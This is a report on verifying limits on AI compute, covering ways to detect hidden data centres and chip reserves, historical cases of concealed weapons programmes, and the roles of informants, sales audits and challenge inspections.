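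Joshua Clymer released a program in 2025 that identifies data centres in satellite images, and its results give evidence of where detection fails. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Clymer labelled one of the 0.5 MW sites as a university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the sample contained or how many ordinary buildings the program wrongly flagged. A perfect score on large sites means less if the sample contained only a few. If the program found ten out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it found 30 out of 30, the miss rate could be up to 10 per cent. Similarly, a program that finds half of all small sites could miss four in a row by chance. The sample also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so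 the test does not show where in that range the program starts to fail.

### Heat from space

Thermal images can show whether equipment is running. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), which sells satellite thermal images, published one of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Warm and cool areas showed which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were in use. At that resolution, a 2,000-square-metre building covers about 160 pixels. In thermal images from the Landsat 8 satellite, whose pixels are 100 metres across, the same building would fill a fifth of a pixel.

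Thermal imaging by satellite would help most with sites that inspectors already know about. For example, a satellite could check regularly that data halls left empty because of a limit on chips remained cold. A state that secretly filled one with chips would risk discovery within days of switching them on, if the sky was clear.

Thermal images are less useful for finding unknown sites, because heat from AI chips looks like heat from any other computers. The Rockdale site in SatVu's demonstration, for example, belongs to a bitcoin mining company. It is also one of the largest data centres in the United States, so the image is little evidence of how small a site the satellite could pick out from its surroundings.

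### Permits and purchases

American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and these permits list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Developers often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity gives another estimate of its size. Epoch AI warns that this estimate is becoming less reliable for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have much less backup power than they would need to run fully. Permits would help inspectors find a company's undeclared cluster, but a government building a secret one would have no reason to publish them.

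Purchases are the only one of these traces that both a stored reserve and a running cluster leave. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that inspectors use suppliers' public statements and private records, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides AI chips. Orders for thousands of fast switches and hundreds of thousands of optical transceivers are much stronger evidence of a large computing cluster than orders for transformers or chillers, which prove little.

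Inspectors could compare the number of switches sold with the number installed at declared sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.25 per cent of a world stock of 40 million, and its switches would be a similarly small share of all switches. The switch audit would therefore need to be about as accurate as the chip count. It would still be worthwhile, because a violator would have to falsify a second set of records and keep it consistent with the first.

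Small orders provide almost no evidence of hidden chips, because a cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 31 switches and one or two chillers, which a university might buy in an ordinary year. A buyer's secrecy doesn't prove much either. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that companies building lawful American data centres often operate through obscure holding companies for as long as possible. Meta, for example, used one called Wildcat LLC.

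Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, infrared images and supplier records as supplements to stronger methods, because a determined state could evade all three. But building a data centre underground or disguising it as another kind of facility would probably involve more contractors and workers, any of whom could reveal it.

### How small a site can be before inspectors miss it

Koopmanschap and Barten rated three ways of looking for hidden sites, first assuming the owner made no effort to hide them and then assuming the owner actively concealed them.

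| Method | Owner hiding the site? | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Electricity records | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
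| | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

They conclude that inspectors could find most unconcealed sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. If sites were concealed, inspectors could not rule out ones of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites and can view a building from the side, but a government can close its airspace to them.

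The ratings for concealed sites are judgements, since nobody has published a test against an owner who was trying to hide one. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that the limit of 10,000 rests on a single study, Clymer's. That study shows that sites of that size can be detected, but it doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones. More effort might find them, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than any published.

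Intercepting a site's internet connection would reveal little about a training run, because the heavy data traffic normally stays inside the building. A run spread over many sites would be easier to detect this way, because the sites have to exchange data regularly. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could help confirm that an underground site was operating, but they have to be close to it, so inspectors would need to suspect the location first.

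Whether a detection limit of 10,000 chips is good enough depends on the ceiling on training compute. A cluster of that size would need most of a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, which gives inspectors time to notice it, but only about three days to pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Even 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, would pass the MIRI limit in 33 days.

Power and cooling set the limit, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW and will have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. A 10 MW site with the same mixture of chips would have about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 22,900 then. Scher and Thiergart cite a similar trend, in which computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year.

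Stored chips do not become more efficient, but better algorithms would let a violator use fewer of them. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a run that takes 100,000 H100s and 150 MW today would take about 2,800 H100s and 4 MW after two years, with the same training time. Inspectors who could reliably find only sites above 10 MW would then miss the run.

### Underwater, underground and disguised sites

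The estimates so far assume a building on land that satellites can see. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could instead hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. They assumed 75 to 100 capsules of about 2 MW each, connected to the shore by cable and covering 2 to 9 hectares. Seawater would cool the chips, so the site would not need the cooling towers and chillers that reveal a data centre on land.

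To find out whether satellites could detect the warmer water, they estimated the rise in temperature:

ΔT = P / (C × v × w × d)

P is the heat released in watts, and C is the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, about 4 million joules. The current flows at v metres per second across a cluster w metres wide, and the heat mixes through the top d metres of water. If a cluster 100 metres wide releases 200 MW and the heat mixes through the top 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the rise to 0.3°C. Sea temperatures vary naturally by at least that much, and coastal currents are usually faster.

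Thermal detection would work better in slow-moving water. In a lake where the water moves at 0.005 metres per second, 150 MW released across 300 metres would warm the full 35-metre depth by about 0.7°C. In summer, when only the top 10 metres mix, the rise would be about 2.4°C. SatVu's newer satellite would not help much at sea despite its 3.5-metre resolution. Its infrared band is unsuited to measuring exact sea temperatures because analysts cannot use it to correct for water vapour in the air.

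Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the capsules' transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 km. Most of that range lies inside a country's territorial waters, which extend about 22 km from the coast. The hum would also be hard to identify because ships, oil platforms and wind farms produce sound at the same frequencies. A single offshore wind turbine is probably louder than the whole cluster would be. Inspectors would probably have to send an underwater drone with sonar to confirm what was there.

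Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables that an underwater cluster needs. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot a ship whose transponder is off. Satellites can also watch the few shipyards able to build large pressure-resistant hulls. Ships would also return to the site to make repairs throughout a training run.

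This surveillance would miss a cable that was already in place when monitoring began, or one that looked like part of a commercial project, such as the underwater data centres that the Chinese company Highlander already runs off Hainan. Even so, Teague and colleagues think a cluster would be much harder to hide on the seabed than in an ordinary industrial building or a mine. Trucks can deliver equipment to a factory without attracting attention, technicians can come and go, and construction at a mine looks like mining. Teague's team suspects that land sites would be easier to detect once running, but that this matters less than how easily a state could disguise their construction.

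That seems right for a cluster of a few thousand chips. At 100,000 H100s, a data centre disguised as a factory or mine would need 120 to 150 MW of power and would release the same amount of heat. Only heavy industry, a big mine, a power station or another data centre could explain a power supply and cooling plant of that size.

### Separating hidden sites from innocent ones

A method that finds most hidden sites can be of little use if it also flags many innocent ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had capacities above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Both ranges are probably too low now, since the estimate left out many company-owned and Chinese sites and the industry has grown. The number above 1 MW would be between 1,325 and 30,000.

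The share of alarms that point to a real violation is

H × d / (H × d + B × f)

H is the number of hidden sites, d is the chance of detecting each one, B is the number of innocent sites that resemble them, and f is the share of these innocent sites that the method wrongly flags. The next table assumes one hidden site, a 90 per cent chance of detecting it and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The first row rounds the number of large data centres up to 2,000 to allow for bitcoin mines and factories. The last two rows are for a hypothetical country with five million commercial buildings, of which 3 per cent have central chillers and 43 per cent have packaged air conditioning, the proportions in the United States.

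| Hidden site | Innocent sites that resemble it | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2,000 large data centres and other steady users | 20 | 4% |
| 1 MW | 30,000 data centres | 300 | 0.3% |
| 1 MW | 150,000 buildings with central chillers | 1,500 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 MW | 2.15 million buildings with packaged air conditioning | 21,500 | 0.004% |

Inspectors could follow up 20 false alarms, but 1,500 would overwhelm them. The table's assumed detection rate of 90 per cent is also too high for small sites, because Clymer's program found none of them. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is an assumption too, and without the program's real rate nobody can say how many buildings it would flag across a country.

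A violator that divides its chips among more sites gives inspectors more chances to find a site. If it spread 10,000 chips across ten sites, and inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of detecting each site, they would have a 65 per cent chance of detecting at least one. But on average, they would also get 300 false alarms from ordinary data centres for the one real alarm.

Combining methods should reduce false alarms. If satellite images and electricity records each wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 30,000 data centres, and their errors were unrelated, only about three innocent sites would be flagged by both. If each method still had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the hidden site, about one alarm in five would then be real. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, urged American intelligence agencies to combine satellite images, infrared sensing and records of the chip supply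 chain. It argued that parties would need high confidence that a rival had no large unreported data centres.

However, the errors would probably be related. An ordinary data centre also has steady power use, large chillers and a substation, so it would raise a false alarm in every test. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Inspectors cannot reliably tell from outside which kind of chip a building contains, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for data centres.

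Inspectors could reduce the number of innocent sites in the search by checking known data centres once and then excluding them. They could start with a commercial database from 451 Research, which lists more than 13,000 data centres, according to Bordelon, who answers research questions for Princeton University's library. If inspectors cleared 95 per cent of the 2,000 sites in the first row of the table, the same method would produce one false alarm instead of 20, and nearly half of its alarms would be real.

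Governments would resist some of these visits because data centres also run classified networks. Cleared sites would need further checks, since a state could put hidden chips in a building that previously held ordinary servers and use its existing power and cooling.

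## How hidden weapons and facilities were found in the past

Treaty inspectors have not yet had to search for hidden AI chips, so the best evidence on how such a search might go comes from past searches for weapons and the facilities that make them. Several states have kept banned weapons or secret factories while claiming to comply with an agreement. Other governments usually took years to learn of them, and seldom did so through routine inspections of declared sites. In two other cases, governments suspected a hidden reactor or weapons that did not exist.

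### Accounting and a defector in Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to declare and give up its biological and chemical weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km. A new UN inspectorate, UNSCOM, checked the declarations. Iraq said it had never made biological weapons and had only run a small research programme with ten staff.

Import records gave United Nations inspectors strong evidence that Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme. In April 1995, the inspectors reported that in 1988 an Iraqi purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrient mixtures used to grow bacteria. Iraq said hospitals needed the media for diagnostic tests. But its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the purchase would have lasted almost two centuries, while the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. The media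 came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although hospitals normally buy packages of 1 kg or less because the media spoil soon after opening.

Inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said the other 17 tonnes had gone to hospitals, where rioters destroyed them and the paperwork after the war. It produced documents to support part of this story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

The missing media showed that Iraq was probably lying, but not what it had made or where. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted producing biological agents for military use but denied putting them into weapons. The rest came out after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan on 7 August. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that the Iraqi government then blamed Kamel for hiding information, invited the inspectors back,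 and on 17 August admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later, an Iraqi general directed the inspectors to a farm where a locked chicken house contained well over half a million pages of documents.

The documents exposed other false declarations. Iraq had said it made no more than 260 kg of the nerve agent VX, all of it experimental. It now admitted making 65 tonnes of a chemical used only for VX, enough for about 90 tonnes of the agent. Inspectors also learned that Iraq had destroyed 83 banned missiles in 1991, not the 89 it had declared. The inflated figure helped hide Iraq's production of its own missile engines.

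Five weeks before Kamel defected, accounting forced Iraq to admit for the first time that it had a biological weapons programme. His defection, which often gets the credit for exposing the programme, then revealed its extent. Inspectors had already visited the main factory, Al Hakam, and had cameras there, but this had not settled the matter. Iraq had presented the factory as a civilian plant, and the cameras could not show that it had produced 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990. UNSCOM supervised the plant's demolition in 1996.

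Chip inspectors would have a harder accounting problem than UN weapons inspectors had in Iraq. Iraq could not account for 44 per cent of the bacterial growth media it imported in 1988, and it had imported more than its hospitals could plausibly have used. A hidden reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 5 per cent of China's stock, and a business could have a believable use for every chip.

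### Insiders and changes of government

The Soviet Union hid a much larger biological programme for longer. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and banned such weapons without providing for inspections. But the Soviet government expanded its weapons research through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

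The first strong hint of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe this explanation. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

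The INF Treaty of 1987 is a closer parallel to a chip ceiling because it began with a count. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and exchanged lists of missiles and sites. The Soviet Union declared and destroyed 239 SS-23 missiles. Before signing, it had given another 72 to its allies, 24 each to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). These undeclared missiles equalled 30 per cent of the declared number.

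The United States learned of the missing SS-23 missiles in March 1990, more than two years after the treaty was signed, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, complained that American intelligence had known too little even to suspect that the missiles were there. Hyde was a Republican congressman sceptical of arms control, but the published figures support his complaint. The Pentagon had estimated in 1988 that there were "over 75" SS-23s, so a Soviet declaration of 200, later raised to 239, looked complete.

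The treaty's inspections covered only the sites on the two lists, so they did not help find the transferred missiles. Richter notes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the allies' own missiles fell outside the verification system. The Soviet Union argued that it had broken no rule, since it had handed over the missiles before signing and the recipients were not parties to the treaty. American officials concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the rules on eliminating warhead sections.

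The United States was partly responsible for the gap. Hafemeister, who had worked on the treaty's record for the Senate, writes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that American negotiators never asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles that West Germany owned. The 72 missiles equalled only 4 per cent of the 1,846 that the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty, so they did little to restore what it had given up. Bulgaria and Slovakia still had a few in 1997, and the last of the allies' missiles were gone by 2002.

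A state preparing for a chip count could send chips to an ally that had not joined the agreement. Inspectors would have no right to visit them there, so the state would not have to hide them.

### Secret nuclear plants

The IAEA has monitored declared nuclear sites well but has a poor record of finding secret ones. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under the agency's standard safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under those safeguards, and inspectors failed to find them. The agency relies mainly on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites.

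Iran had worked on centrifuges in secret since 1985. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, about two years after construction began. Many analysts suspect that an intelligence service gave the group its information. Inspectors who visited in February 2003 found a small pilot plant and underground halls big enough for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran then suspended enrichment for a time and accepted stronger inspections.

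The rules in force when Iran began building Natanz did not require it to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran could therefore argue that it had been free to build the plant in secret. An agreement that covered only chips would likewise let a country build empty data halls in secret.

Iran's second enrichment plant, Fordow, became public in September 2009, two or three years after work on it began. Iran reported it to the IAEA a few days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about it. American officials said they had been watching the site for years. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, roughly a third of the number then installed at Natanz. It was discovered before it began operating, early enough for governments to respond. The UN imposed new sanctions in 2010, but Iran finished the plant.

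Libya's secret nuclear programme was discovered through its supplier. From 1997, Libya bought centrifuge parts from a network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, and it eventually ordered 10,000 centrifuges. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying thousands of parts to Libya. Libya, which had already opened secret talks with Britain and the United States, renounced the programme in December. Inspectors found that it had tested only small groups of centrifuges and had declared none of this work.

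When Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004, Muammar Gaddafi's officials left out a small reserve of several hundred shells filled with mustard agent. Other governments praised Libya's disarmament, and the reserve stayed hidden until Gaddafi fell in 2011 and the new government reported it.

### A chemical declaration with gaps

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and foreign ships had removed the last of the declared stock by mid-2014. By then inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had doubts about the declaration. They later found traces of chemical agents at places where Syria had reported no work on them, and Syria repeatedly amended its account.

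In April 2017, another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Syria had evidently kept some of its sarin or the ability to make it. The inspectors had raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration, and 19 were still unresolved when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors in, and in 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, several times the number Assad had declared.

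The inspectors knew within about a year that Syria's declaration was unreliable, but after ten more years of questions they still had not found everything it left out. Any member of the convention can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, but none has ever done so (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

### An empty tunnel in North Korea

In August 1998, the *New York Times* reported that spy satellites had photographed thousands of North Koreans digging into a mountain near Yongbyon, the country's nuclear centre. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its nuclear weapons programme, and a hidden reactor would have broken that agreement. The Pentagon denied that the story was accurate, but the press largely ignored the denial, according to the Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction*.

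It was reasonable to suspect that the underground site at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Geumchang-ri) was meant for a nuclear reactor. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the crew working there had also built the Yongbyon complex. Workers had removed enough soil to make room for a reactor, and nearby dams and a pipeline could have supplied cooling water.

American inspectors waited nine months to get in. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. In May 1999, a team of fourteen measured and filmed the tunnels. Nearly all of them were bare rock, and the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the State Department report reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The layout was also unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, according to FAS, an American scientists' group. *State Department Release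 on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found the site unchanged a year later.

The false alarm nearly ended the 1994 agreement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil the United States had promised North Korea, and released $35 million for it only at the last minute and with conditions. The United States denied paying for access, but it agreed to a potato-growing project as part of the inspection deal. NTI reports that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about as much as it had originally demanded. North Korea's news agency said the visit had left the United States "in an embarrassing position", according to the Acronym Institute.

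The search was also in the wrong place, because North Korea was acquiring equipment to enrich uranium elsewhere in these years. American officials did not confront the country about this until 2002.

Inspectors could still settle the question at Kumchang-ri after nine months, because nobody could have installed a reactor there and removed it without leaving signs. The same delay could make a visit to a chip site pointless, because the owner of a large cluster could finish a forbidden training run within three months, remove the chips and show the inspectors an empty hall with a large power supply.

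### Weapons that Iraq no longer had

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present. After defecting, Kamel told inspectors in Amman that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began and that he had ordered the destruction of its chemical weapons, according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995). Governments that cited his defection as proof of Iraqi deceit gave this part of his account much less weight.

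Inspectors could not simply take his word for it. They estimated what might remain by subtraction:

missing stock = imported + produced − used − destroyed − found

Iraq had few reliable records of what it had destroyed, so United Nations inspectors could confirm the destruction of only some items and counted the rest as missing. In 1996, they described the missing quantities as "relatively minor, but highly significant".

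By early 2003, the amount of Iraq's growth media that inspectors could not account for had shrunk from 17 tonnes to about two. They also could not verify the destruction of 1.6 tonnes of VX, about 50 missile warheads and about 20 missiles. Another 6,526 chemical bombs were in doubt because Iraq might have dropped fewer in its war with Iran than it had claimed. UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM, compiled its list of open questions from Iraq's declarations, suppliers' information, inspection reports and intelligence. Each gap could have been due to a hidden weapon, undocumented destruction or an error in a record from the 1980s.

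American and British officials presented many of the gaps in Iraq's weapons accounting as probable weapons stocks. They also relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile germ-weapon laboratories and later admitted inventing them. UNMOVIC's inspectors had found no such stocks by March 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then found only scattered old munitions. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological weapons then too. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

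Iraq had made the mistake much more likely by lying for years, and Saddam later told American interrogators that he had wanted Iran to remain unsure about his weapons. But the accounting problem could arise without lies. A company that scrapped 50,000 chips without recording their serial numbers would leave the same gap in the records as one that had hidden them. If the agreement required inspectors to watch chips being scrapped or to examine the remains, fewer honest owners would be unable to account for their chips.

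### How the cases compare

In the table, the time hidden runs from when the ban or the duty to declare took effect, except for the nuclear programmes, where it runs from the start of construction or buying.

| Case | What was hidden | Compared with the declaration | Time hidden | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's biological weapons | 191 filled bombs and warheads, and the purpose of a factory | None declared | 4 years | Import records, then a defection |
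| Soviet biological weapons | A programme employing tens of thousands | None declared | 14 years | A defector |
| SS-23 missiles | 72 missiles | 30% of the number declared | Over 2 years | East Germany's announcement |
| Natanz | Halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | No enrichment declared | 2 years | An exile group, perhaps with help from intelligence |
| Fordow | A plant for 3,000 centrifuges | About a third of those at Natanz | 2–3 years | Intelligence services |
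| Libya's nuclear programme | Test centrifuges and orders for 10,000 more | No enrichment declared | 6 years | Intelligence on the supplier, then Libya's own decision |
| Syria's chemical weapons | Unknown | 1,300 tonnes declared | Up to 11 years | Inspectors' samples, a new attack, then a change of government |
| Kumchang-ri | Nothing | Not applicable | 9 months to disprove | A visit |
| Iraq in 2003 | No significant stocks | Not applicable | 18 months after the invasion to disprove | A search of the occupied country |

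People with inside knowledge were the most common source of discovery. Defectors exposed most of what outsiders learned about the Soviet programme and prompted Iraq's fullest admissions, while new governments opened Syria's sites and disclosed Libya's leftover shells. Intelligence services found Fordow and Libya's suppliers, and probably contributed more than the public record shows, since they rarely explain how they learn things. Insiders can also mislead, as Curveball did.

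Accounting often gave an early warning. It exposed Iraq's false story about growth media and cast doubt on Syria's declaration. According to Baker, the IAEA's first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. In each case, accounting showed that a declaration was false or incomplete, but inspectors needed other evidence to learn what was missing. A gap in the accounts does not prove that a hidden stock exists, as the case of Iraq in 2003 showed.

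Discovery took at least two years in every case of real concealment, and more than ten in some. A violator with stored chips and a powered site ready would need about two to eight months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. But if the chips had already been in storage for several years, inspectors would also have had those years to find them.

Working facilities were easier for outsiders to find than stocks. Natanz and Fordow both became public before they had begun large-scale production. Outsiders learned of the Iraqi bombs, the SS-23s and Libya's shells from governments that held them, not by searching. The sample is small, however, and a civilian purpose could disguise even a large facility. Biopreparat's institutes and Al Hakam were ordinary-looking workplaces whose locations were no secret. A hidden chip reserve would resemble the SS-23s while in storage, but once running it would be more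 like Al Hakam, because its owner could call it a commercial data centre.

### The programmes nobody found

All these cases were eventually discovered. A programme that stayed secret cannot appear in the record, so the record makes discovery look more likely and quicker than it is. Suppose ten secret programmes start in the same year and each has a 10 per cent chance of discovery every year. After ten years, outsiders would have found six or seven of them, on average between the fourth and fifth year. A historian who saw only those cases would conclude that programmes typically stay secret for less than five years, although the true average is ten.

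The known cases came to light after Iraq had lost a war, East Germany's communist government had collapsed, and Gaddafi and Assad had lost power. Similar stocks in states that stayed stable could still be hidden. A chip agreement would depend mainly on the United States and China, and neither could plan on the other's government falling.

Baker gives two reasons to think few large nuclear secrets remain. States build nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which they gain only if others know about the weapons, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is much weaker for chips. A stored reserve deters nobody, and a state that used one to train a powerful model could benefit from the model without saying where it came from. Scher also expects covert AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few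 chips and leaves few other physical traces.

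## Informants, inspections and the odds of discovery

If a hidden reserve of chips leaves few physical traces, inspectors have to rely on the people who know about it and on records of where the chips went. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for agreements on AI. Three use hardware, namely functions built into the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure such things as power use. This hardware can show what declared chips are doing, but a hidden reserve would not have it. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence make up the other three layers and can also reveal undeclared chips.

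*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, estimates that governments could verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years, with serious effort. One scheme it describes needs new monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust to analyse the results, so it too would mainly cover declared sites.

### Insiders

A whistleblower can reveal a stored reserve as easily as a running cluster, but far fewer people would know about the reserve. Storing chips takes drivers, guards and a few officials to falsify the records. Running them also takes electricians, technicians and AI researchers. If m people know the secret, and each has an independent chance p of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

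1 − (1 − p)^m

Suppose p is one in a thousand. A secret shared by 50 people then has a 5 per cent chance of coming out each year. With 200 people the chance is 18 per cent, and with 500 it is 39 per cent.

Nobody knows the right value of p, and it could be far lower in a police state. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for 14 years before a senior defector exposed it. If it employed 20,000 people on average, it produced one informant per 280,000 person-years. At that rate, a project of 500 people would have a 0.2 per cent chance of exposure each year. The rate is probably too low for AI, since many Soviet staff knew little of the programme's purpose and few could leave the country, while many AI researchers have worked or studied abroad and would know whom to contact.

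A state can reduce the risk that someone will inform on it by telling as few people as possible, giving the rest a cover story and threatening anyone who talks. A treaty can forbid retaliation, but the accused government would have to enforce that rule. Informants would therefore need a way to report to someone outside the country, and probably a promise of asylum for themselves and their families. They would also need to recognize a violation, and a technician who installs servers has no reason to suspect one unless there is a public register of declared sites to check.

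Interviews let inspectors choose whom to question instead of waiting for someone to come forward. MIRI's researchers estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. They guess that if the best 500 stopped working on frontier research, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. Inspectors could keep track of that few people, and would notice if dozens of them stopped publishing and could not explain where they worked.

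Interviews with scientists would reveal little about stored chips, because storing chips takes no research. They also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. A government can also coach its scientists or insist on having an official in the room. To prevent this in Iraq, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right in 2002 to interview scientists abroad and bring their families out with them.

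MIRI also suggests stationing auditors permanently inside companies that used to do frontier research. The American nuclear industry is a precedent, since every power plant has at least two resident government inspectors. An auditor at an AI company might notice researchers or equipment leaving for an unnamed project. A state could avoid this kind of detection by recruiting from universities or the armed forces.

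### Intelligence services

Intelligence services do not need the other party's permission to look for hidden chips. A running cluster is easier for them to detect than a stored one because it has more staff to recruit, more messages to intercept and more deliveries to follow. To find stored chips, they would need a source among the few people who knew about them, or evidence from when the chips went missing.

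*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical surveillance cheap, fills the information environment with noise and disinformation, and perhaps weakens the security of electronic communications. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents. This would most benefit states that already watch their populations closely.

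Even a correct tip can be hard to use. A government that names the suspect site may expose its source, and other governments may not believe the accusation, especially after the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. An inspection can provide evidence that everyone can see, if the chips are still there when the inspectors arrive.

### Sales records

An audit of sales records works as well on stored chips as on running ones, because it traces where each chip went rather than what it is doing. Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random from a manufacturer's records and ask the buyers to show them those chips. If a share h of the recorded chips is missing, a sample of k chips will include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − h)^k.

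The samples can be small. If the records included every chip in a reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 5 per cent of China's current stock, a sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the reserve. For a reserve of 10,000, inspectors would need to check about 600 to have the same chance.

A chip that an audit finds missing may have an innocent explanation, and the audit fails if the records are false, as they could be for chips that a state makes itself. Smugglers have made chips harder to trace by using several distributors and, according to CNAS, by labelling shipments as tea or toys. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

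New rules have made chips somewhat easier to trace. The American rule of January 2026 that permits H200 sales to China requires chipmakers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and to show that those customers check their own customers, according to Astral Codex Ten. An outside laboratory must also confirm that the chips are no faster than reported. The AI Futures Project would also require government permission for every resale. None of these measures helps find chips whose whereabouts were already unknown when the rules began.

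### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets one party demand a short-notice visit to a site that another party has not declared. Under the best-known version, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, or about five days in all.

Five days would be enough to empty a store of hidden chips. A reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 550 racks, which a few dozen lorries could carry, although satellites or the drivers might reveal the move. A running cluster is harder to remove, and its power supply, cooling pipes and cable trays would remain, though the owner could claim that the hall had held a lawful computer.

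To protect secrets, the host may also restrict what inspectors see. For example, the convention allows the host to cover sensitive equipment, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way. Disputes over such restrictions would be common under a chip agreement, especially at military data centres.

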